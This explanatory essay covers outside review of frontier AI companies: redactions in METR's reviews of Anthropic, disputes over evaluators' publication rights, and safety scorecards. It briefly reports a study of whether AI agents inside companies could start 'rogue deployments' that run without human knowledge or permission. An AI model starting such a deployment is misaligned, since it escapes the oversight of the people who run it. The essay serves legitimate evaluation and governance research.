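METR now puts a short redaction statement near the top of its reviews, covering what right the company had to cut the text, whether it used that right, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on anything the company cut. The last part is the most useful because a single cut can remove the main reason for a conclusion and do more harm than fifty trivial ones.

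Jurkovic and colleagues had little to disclose about redactions or changes in their October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment section. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's pre-publication check. They made minor changes to wording, clarity and method after Anthropic commented.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One weakness of this statement is that METR decides which redactions are important enough to mention, and a different reviewer might choose a different threshold. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it did not flag these individually because it didn't consider them relevant enough.

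A redaction statement also appears only in a published review, which matters if the company can veto publication. Suppose outsiders write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. The favourable share rises from 60 percent of the reviews written to 86 percent of those published, yet all seven published reviews could truthfully say that the company made no redactions. Anthropic let METR publish its critical review in May, which is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its veto this way, but one published criticism can't show how many reviews went unpublished.

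### The assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR's largest test of this approach is its assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

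The access covered much more than company documents. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the assessment, METR says it included internal figures on the main stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR calls this access unprecedented.

METR's main estimate is that improvement on well-specified tasks is now twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

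The public can examine part of the evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, to compare how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but it doesn't account for uncertainty about how to analyse the data. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

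The estimated speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic's. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its own figures could be the better guide. The practical difference is large, because a year at 1.4 would bring about 17 months of progress at the old pace, while a year at 1.9 would bring nearly two years' worth.

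Unreleased models also strongly influence the benchmark result. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. Outsiders can see METR's figure for the trend but can't run those models to check the scores.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, other causes alone would have raised the rate to about 1.2 times its old level.

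#### What Anthropic removed

The redaction statement is much less reassuring than the one on the misalignment review. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions about risk. METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions. Anthropic made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

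METR responded by disclosing the extent of the cuts and adding a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text together covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some cuts were hard to describe accurately without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. The table marks many cuts that readers would otherwise miss, so they can see which of METR's conclusions no longer have public evidence to support them.

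METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know about such bottlenecks more than about last year's benchmark scores, yet the public has less evidence to examine on this subject than on any other.

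The redacted evidence does not seem to have narrowed METR's main estimate much. METR's overall range of about 1.3 to 3 is nearly as wide as the range of 1.1 to 2.9 it got by applying different methods to the benchmark data. The two ranges measure slightly different things, so the comparison is rough. The redacted evidence may have done more to persuade METR that the acceleration was real, or that AI was causing it.

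There are still good reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR had time and access, and Anthropic did not pay it. The finding also contradicted Anthropic's August report, so the company evidently did not use redaction to remove the criticism. Mowshowitz was surprised to learn that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The finding is more convincing from people who changed their minds after seeing confidential data than it would be from people who had already predicted it.

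The main reason for caution is METR's own statement that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. A trustworthy reviewer could confirm a single redacted number, but when experts can reasonably interpret the evidence differently, readers also need to know how other experts would interpret it, and Anthropic's redactions prevent those experts from trying.

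Anthropic's reason for the cuts is plausible. An analysis of what slows its research could show a rival where to spend money, which would be harmful if the rival were less careful. But that analysis is central to the question METR was asking, so any cut that kept it secret would have weakened the public case.

Showing the redacted material to someone else in confidence partly solves the problem. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A subpoena would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it, though few members of Congress could interpret it without their own experts.

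### The terms that decide what a review is worth

Outside review of AI models began on much weaker terms. METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, later asked people not to say it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found and no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release.

The mistakes a reviewer can find depend on what the reviewer has access to. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they describe as relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report. They could find a gap in the argument or a conclusion stronger than its evidence, but they would have had little chance of noticing a misreported test result. They agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms for evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

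The company's choice of questions is easier to overlook. A reviewer who assesses a section of a company's report starts from the threats the company chose to include and how it defined them. The reviewer may point out a missing threat, but has less time and evidence to investigate it. Anthropic's August report includes a review of its misalignment argument by Claude, according to its contents page. Claude may well find errors, but its review adds no independence because it is the company's own product.

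METR had more freedom in the Frontier Risk Report, which it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

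METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public information could appear in the public report, but they had no right to approve that report as a whole. METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some of its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

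But any of the four companies could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth had taken part and withdrawn. METR also admits that it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A commenter on the report argued that this restraint reflects an imbalance, since the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

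#### Payment

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it does use a significant amount of free model access from the companies it studies. In the acceleration assessment, it used Anthropic's free access mostly to analyse data. METR could lose such access if a company became hostile, but that would be a much smaller loss than a consultancy might face if it lost a large contract.

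In September 2026, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, though, as The Next Web pointed out at the time, Anthropic said in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way. Anthropic's October criteria for independence also say that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

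The Accenture managers responsible for the Anthropic contract may worry about losing it, even though the firm is so large that it could hardly depend on one AI company's fees. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate customers, so the evaluator's parent company benefits when those customers trust the model. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them, and regulators try to limit it by restricting what else auditors may sell to a client.

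#### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Access | Payment | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | None | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and a private version of the risk report | None, apart from free model access | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
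| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information at four companies | None, apart from free model access | Could redact or leave silently, but could not block the report |
| Anthropic and Faculty, from September 2026 | Embedded in the company | Anthropic pays | Probably review and sign-off, as with other new evaluators |
| OpenAI's stated terms, October 2026 | Varies, with plans for outside tests during training | Unstated | Removes secret details, and evaluators may disclose large cuts |

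The acceleration assessment had by far the deepest access at a single company, and its public version also left out the most evidence. The two are probably connected. A reviewer who sees only a polished report has few secrets to reveal, so the company can easily approve the review without cuts. A review with no redactions is therefore less impressive when the reviewer saw little.

### The dispute over publication rights

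In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals.

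The timing matters because the companies' positions were changing. According to the account summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Stan reports that firms new to the work need Anthropic's approval for their reports while they get to know its models. OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large.

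These replies confirm much of the story. Anthropic acknowledges that it can approve new evaluators' reports, and new evaluators are the least likely to have a reputation that would survive a public dispute with the company. If the concern is inexperience, Anthropic could correct factual errors and explain its disagreements in a published response, without the power to block a report. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that laboratories already using it let reviewers publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, some developers have accepted far looser terms than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking.

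Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced it had begun giving METR employee-like access. A Japanese news article, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), reports that six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to its headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

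A company that can't veto an outside report may still be able to remove the evidence that would make it convincing. When METR announced the acceleration assessment three weeks later, it wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that some of the "key findings" behind its conclusions about risk had been redacted. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise about key findings, unless he meant only the final conclusions. Readers should check whether a company has promised to leave the evidence unredacted or only the conclusions, because accepting a conclusion without seeing its evidence takes much more trust.

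The measures against leaks could also affect what evaluators find. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Staff might speak less frankly in interviews with an observer present. The ban could make a small evaluator more dependent on a single company, and it would make projects like the four-company Frontier Risk Report harder to staff.

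Evaluators have less intrusive ways to protect secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. These measures mainly guard against accidental leaks, though limiting who knows what also reduces the damage a dishonest employee could do. They can't settle disputes over what the evaluator wants to publish, which may worry a company more than an accidental leak. A person with experience of these dealings told Reuters that the secrets companies value most can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

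### How much assurance the reviews provide

Readers need a way to tell a brief check of a company's document from a long investigation, since reporters may call both "independent". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. The January 2026 proposal calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors assume progressively less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out materially significant deception by the company.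 Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

The proposal predates the METR reviews, so placing them on the scale is a matter of judgement. The misalignment review is at AAL-1 at best, and arguably below it, because the reviewers relied entirely on the company's own report. The Frontier Risk Report covered whole companies and their internal models, which is characteristic of AAL-2, but the companies controlled much of the information and could withdraw. The acceleration assessment probably comes closest to AAL-2 in access, but it examined one question in depth, while AAL-2 calls for a more complete picture of the company's risks.

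None of the three comes near AAL-4. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices at the time would not stand up to a developer that tried to game them. Access has improved since, but outside reviewers still depend on employees to tell them which data exist and where to look.

Brundage and colleagues would also change the terms under which auditors work. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the company and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions, and their boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the unredacted report. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Three of the proposal's listed authors work at METR, so evaluators are partly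 making recommendations about their own profession, although most of the requirements would make their work harder.

The proposal also calls for a statement of the conditions under which an audit's findings stop being valid. METR gathered its evidence for the Frontier Risk Report between 16 February and 16 March 2026, and expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. Its relatively mild conclusion therefore applies to the models of early 2026 and may not hold by December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

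In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), again giving her own views and not METR's, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies do not make structured, standard claims about losing control of AI that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. She wants the evidence made public so that the field can develop standards, which it can't do if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

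Brundage and colleagues put more weight on confidential access for experts. Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different claims. A trusted auditor can privately confirm that a company trained its staff, kept a record or used a certain amount of computing power, and the public loses little by not seeing the files. But whether AI will keep accelerating its own development is a scientific question on which informed people disagree, and one team's verdict on secret evidence is a poor substitute for open debate, however honest the team is. If the evidence has to stay secret, a company could at least let a second team examine it separately and publish its own estimate, which would show readers how much the estimate depends on who makes it.

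## Comparing companies with published scores

A review of one company's evidence can't show whether that company is more careful than its rivals. Comparative audits score many companies on the same questions, but scores from different audits are often hard to reconcile. In 2025, for example, one team gave xAI 14 points out of 100 for transparency, and another gave it about 80 percent.

### How a comparative audit is built

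An auditor first chooses which documents to read. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks. SaferAI's earlier ratings also used system cards and research papers, which could favour large companies because they publish more. When an auditor reads only frameworks, a company gets no credit for a good practice its framework doesn't mention.

Stelling and colleagues adapted their scoring criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and they call the result an aspirational benchmark. Low scores were therefore likely. An auditor who based the criteria on what AI companies already do would give the same documents much higher scores.

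A company's score depends partly on how the criteria are weighted, and equal weighting is also a choice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives one point for each of 100 indicators, so a company earns as much for publishing an organisation chart of the teams behind its model as for publishing its risk thresholds.

Scoring may use yes-or-no answers, percentages or letter grades. Simple scales are easier to apply consistently, but they can't separate an excellent answer from a barely adequate one. Scorers can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. Two members of Wan's team independently scored each of 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. They settled the other 138 by discussion. That is about 11 points per company, more than the gap between several companies in the final ranking.

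Some auditors also let companies respond before publication. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores, and the companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators each. The average score rose almost 10 points, to about 41. A published score therefore partly reflects how much effort the company put into the audit.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

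Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100 percent, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may". They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate.

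The overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI came second with 33. No company reached 50 percent in any of the four areas.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. It would score 54 percent, three times the median. This is a good reply to companies that say stronger frameworks are impractical, because another company has already written each provision. The figure is probably a little too high, though, because picking the best of twelve scores tends to favor those the researchers marked too generously. A developer far from the frontier can also promise strict limits that it may never have to apply.

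The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 percent and the best provisions together would earn 75.

| Governance practice | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | 75%, shared by six companies | Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight scored 0% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42, 90% | Nine scored 0% |
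| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0% |
| Risk oversight by the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine scored 10% or less |

Most companies describe how they make decisions but assign few people to challenge those decisions. Banks and nuclear operators have had such people for decades, so AI companies could copy their arrangements without waiting for new research. Risk analysis is harder to fix by copying, since even the best provisions combined would score only 39 percent.

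The results on risk tolerance show why. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but none of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, states what probability of such harm it would accept. No company scored above 10 percent for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as the largest share of attacks that may get through. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, an issue that Anthropic and OpenAI later disputed with evaluators.

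Anthropic's first place depends on the weight given to governance, where it scored 49 percent to OpenAI's 35. OpenAI averages 32.7 percent across the other three areas and Anthropic 29.3. If governance counted for less than about 19 percent of the total instead of 25, OpenAI would come first. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind (21 percent to 20) also depends on governance, because the two companies tie when it is left out.

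SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with a score of 24 percent. The researchers disclose this help, and readers can check the reasoning behind G42's marks.

Some of the scores are now out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and gave it half marks for its commitment to pause. Version 3 removed that commitment but added risk reports and more outside review, so its score could rise or fall. Google DeepMind lost marks partly because most of its risks had only one threshold, and version 3.1 of its policy later added a lower level. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

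### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety. Of its 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025. IBM scored highest with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

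Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher scores reproduce the published average of 40.69, so those are the ones to use.

That average was 58 a year earlier. Most of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so it doesn't show that companies became far more secretive. The scores of the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average. The five companies that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5.

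Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret because the indicators changed too. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, and they deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a general description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published the same kind of information in both years could therefore have lost points. Finding out how many would require scoring the 2025 documents again on the 2024 indicators.

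Some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The losses were concentrated in two companies. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while the scores of the other seven rose slightly on average. Mistral's main model had changed from one that anyone could download to one that it kept closed.

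The total score can mislead a reader interested in safety. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, mostly because it disclosed almost nothing about its data and computing power, but it scored 60 percent on the risk indicators, the same as Anthropic, and 80 percent on safeguards built into the model. IBM's 95 can mislead in the other direction, because IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, which makes the model much less likely to have the dangerous abilities that safety frameworks are meant to catch.

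Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

#### Scoring by machine

The Transparency Index took a year to produce, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used software to score 50 models for less than $3. The software searches the web for documentation on each subject, and three language models then decide by majority vote whether the subject is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests and critical risks together make up 45 percent of the total score.

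Many of the best-known developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 percent, while most others scored below 60. The largest gap concerned deception by models, a subject worth four points per model. The 50 models together lost 148 of 200 points on deception, 124 of 200 on false statements and 116 of 200 on child safety.

At this price an auditor could repeat the exercise every week, which no human panel could do, but it is hard to know when the software is wrong. Wan and colleagues also tried an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted their own reports. For the average company, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and the researchers often needed expertise to recognize them. A vote among three models won't catch an error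 that all three make. Mamirov and colleagues' description also needs a correction, since it refers to 23 scored subjects but their table lists 36.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on subjects such as outside testing and the security of model weights. Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned these into a scoring rubric in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent.

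Security for model weights had the lowest average score, 17 percent. Wan and colleagues report that 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing on the subject by the end of 2024. Those companies may have guarded their weights well without describing how, but the public couldn't tell whether they had kept the promise.

A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed such measures. They partly credit their own index, which had led some companies to publish the information for the first time. The improvement is hard to measure because the two studies cover different companies, but it is fairly good evidence that asking companies a specific question can get them to disclose information they had not disclosed under a general promise.

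### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its July 2026 assessment covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Staff gathered evidence until 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

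| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The weakest area was existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+.

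Letter grades can make small changes look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed the higher grade by only 0.02. xAI's decline is much clearer over a longer period. It scored 1.23 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that July, and a year later its score had fallen by almost half. Anthropic's score barely changed over the same period, from 2.64 to 2.66.

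The panel can consider things a checklist would miss, such as whether a company's lobbying fits its public statements. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects broad agreement among the experts or the average of an A and an F. Some indicators also measure a company's relationship with the institute. Of the ten on information sharing, one is whether the company answered the survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still publish excellent safety reports.

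### What has changed since each audit

| Audit | Evidence | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, White House commitments | Public information to the end of 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all replaced their frameworks |
| Wan and colleagues | Main models as of May 2025 | Newer models have replaced most of them, and SB 53 has taken effect |
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks published by late 2025 | Anthropic has moved from version 2.2 to 3.4, and Google DeepMind from 3.0 to 3.1 |
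| Mamirov and colleagues | Web documentation in 2025, including for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 | Newer models have their own system cards |
| Future of Life Institute | Public information and survey answers to 3 June 2026 | Anthropic has moved from version 3.3 to 3.4, and OpenAI has been rewriting its framework |

### Working out a score by hand

Readers can also score a document themselves. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers a rubric with eight categories. The reader rates each category from 0 (absent or purely rhetorical) to 4 (ready for an audit), multiplies its weight by the rating divided by four, and adds up the results:

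score = sum of (weight × rating ÷ 4)

Samadi applies this to the clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that promises to publish test results and reasons for major deployments.

| Category | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Threat and path to harm | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Evidence on capabilities | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Threshold and what follows from it | 12 | 3 | 9 |
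| Safeguards and residual risk | 18 | 2 | 9 |
| Governance and challenge | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Transparency, redaction and uncertainty | 10 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Monitoring and revision | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | | 61 |

Suppose a reader thinks safeguards matter more and raises their weight from 18 to 30. The other seven weights must then fall from 82 to 70 in total, which reduces their points proportionally, from 52 to 44.4. Safeguards now contribute 15 points instead of 9, so this large change in one weight lowers the total score only from 61 to 59.4.

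The effect on a ranking can be much bigger. Under Samadi's weights, a hypothetical second document that rates 4 for safeguards and 2 for everything else scores 59 and ranks below OpenAI's clause. If the weight on safeguards rises from 18 to 30, the document scores 65 and ranks well above the clause. The order reverses once that weight passes about 21, and nobody could say that 18 is right and 22 is wrong. Samadi describes the weights as approximate and doesn't intend the rubric for ranking companies.

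Ratings often affect the score more than weights do. In its clause, OpenAI promises evidence on capabilities and safeguards but doesn't give any, so a stricter reader might rate both categories 1 instead of 2, which would lower the score to 53. If the reader rated every category one point lower, the score would fall to 36.

Samadi also asks for a separate label of high, medium or low confidence in the evidence, and gives this clause "medium". The label helps prevent readers from mistaking a well-organised document's high score for proof. Redacted material can earn partial credit if the document explains what is missing and why, while unreported work earns little or no credit.

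### Why the rankings disagree

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 46 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 31 | D+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 41 | C |
| xAI | 16% | 14 | F |

Much of the disagreement arises because the scores measure different things. The first column covers promises, the second covers disclosure, and the third covers both along with conduct, such as how a company responds to incidents. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on promises because its framework describes threats in more detail and uses firmer language. Google scores well above Meta on disclosure. The panel also rates Google DeepMind higher, because it counts research and other work that a framework doesn't show. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

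A company's conduct can differ from its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but Stelling and colleagues note that it released Grok 4 without a model card. In a study of frameworks alone, xAI would still get credit for the commitment.

The two scores for xAI's transparency are based on different questions and different documents. Wan and colleagues assessed Grok 3 and asked mostly about matters other than safety. Mamirov and colleagues included xAI's later card for Grok 4.1, which concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, the subjects they weighted most heavily. xAI may also have improved its documentation between the two models. Neither score is necessarily wrong, but it would be very misleading to report that xAI is "80 percent transparent".

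Most of these audits also score whether something is present rather than how good it is. A company can earn marks from Stelling and colleagues for having clear thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time, and for using outside auditors even if they lack the necessary skills. In the Transparency Index, a company that lacks some information, such as its energy use, can get the point by naming the supplier that has it. That rule is fair to the company, but the reader still doesn't learn how much energy the model used.

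Judgement accounts for much of the rest. The panel used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and drew on its evidence, but gave Anthropic a B- in an area where Stelling and colleagues gave it 34 percent. Anthropic's policy had changed in between, but the scores probably differ mainly because the two groups had different ideas of what a good mark means. Because they shared indicators, their results are not fully independent, and their agreement on Anthropic's first place shouldn't count as two separate findings.

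These scores are more reliable for large gaps than for small ones. Anthropic's framework makes many more specific promises than Cohere's under almost any reasonable weighting of the criteria, but whether it makes more than OpenAI's depends on choices that the auditor could easily have made differently. For most purposes, the score on a single criterion is more useful than the total. For example, an official worried about governance can learn more from the fact that seven of twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit than from the ranking.

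### Whether openness invites criticism

A company that publishes more gives critics more to examine. Outsiders could find the gaps in Anthropic's misalignment argument only because Anthropic had published the argument's structure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led its coverage of the panel's grades with weakened commitments to pause, which the panel attributed to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F, but they didn't face that criticism because they had no published frameworks to weaken.

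Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits helps explain why many more companies publish tests of abilities than tests of risks. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report for their index also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page. Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. Anthropic and xAI didn't submit reports either, but the researchers scored them because of their importance.

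More open companies usually score higher. Of the nine companies the Future of Life Institute scored, the five that answered its survey took the top five places. Companies that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index scored about twice as high as those whose information the researchers had to find themselves. Some of this advantage comes from taking part, since a company can supply facts that outsiders couldn't find. But the companies that took part also seem to be more open in general. On six indicators that outsiders could check without the companies' help, participants averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others.

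A company that discloses a lot may score higher but get worse press coverage. An auditor can reduce this unfairness by reporting "failed" separately from "unknown". In a hypothetical example with 100 criteria, Company A publishes enough to be judged on 80, of which it passes 56 and fails 24, and the other 20 are unknown. Company B publishes enough to be judged on only 20, of which it passes 16 and fails 4, and the other 80 are unknown.

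| Method | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Count the known failures | 24 | 4 |
| Share passed where the auditor could judge | 70% | 80% |
| Treat silence as failure | 56 out of 100 | 16 out of 100 |
| Show the possible range | 56 to 76 | 16 to 96 |

The first two methods reward Company B for its silence. The third is reasonable for an audit of disclosure, but its result shouldn't be presented as a measure of safety, because Company B may have good practices it hasn't described. The range is the least misleading of the four. It also gives Company B a reason to publish more if its practices are good, because the company can raise its lowest possible score only by providing evidence.

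Auditors can also give credit for admitting a weakness, as Staufer and colleagues do when a report explains why it had no outside review. Auditors could likewise give companies credit for explaining why they broke or weakened a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its commitment to pause, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. An auditor could mark down all three for the weaker promises but give Anthropic credit for its explanation.

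If scores give too much credit for openness, a company could collect points by publishing hundreds of pages on minor matters. Samadi addresses this by rating the connections between the parts of a claim, such as whether a threshold leads to a decision, so that merely mentioning a threshold earns little credit.

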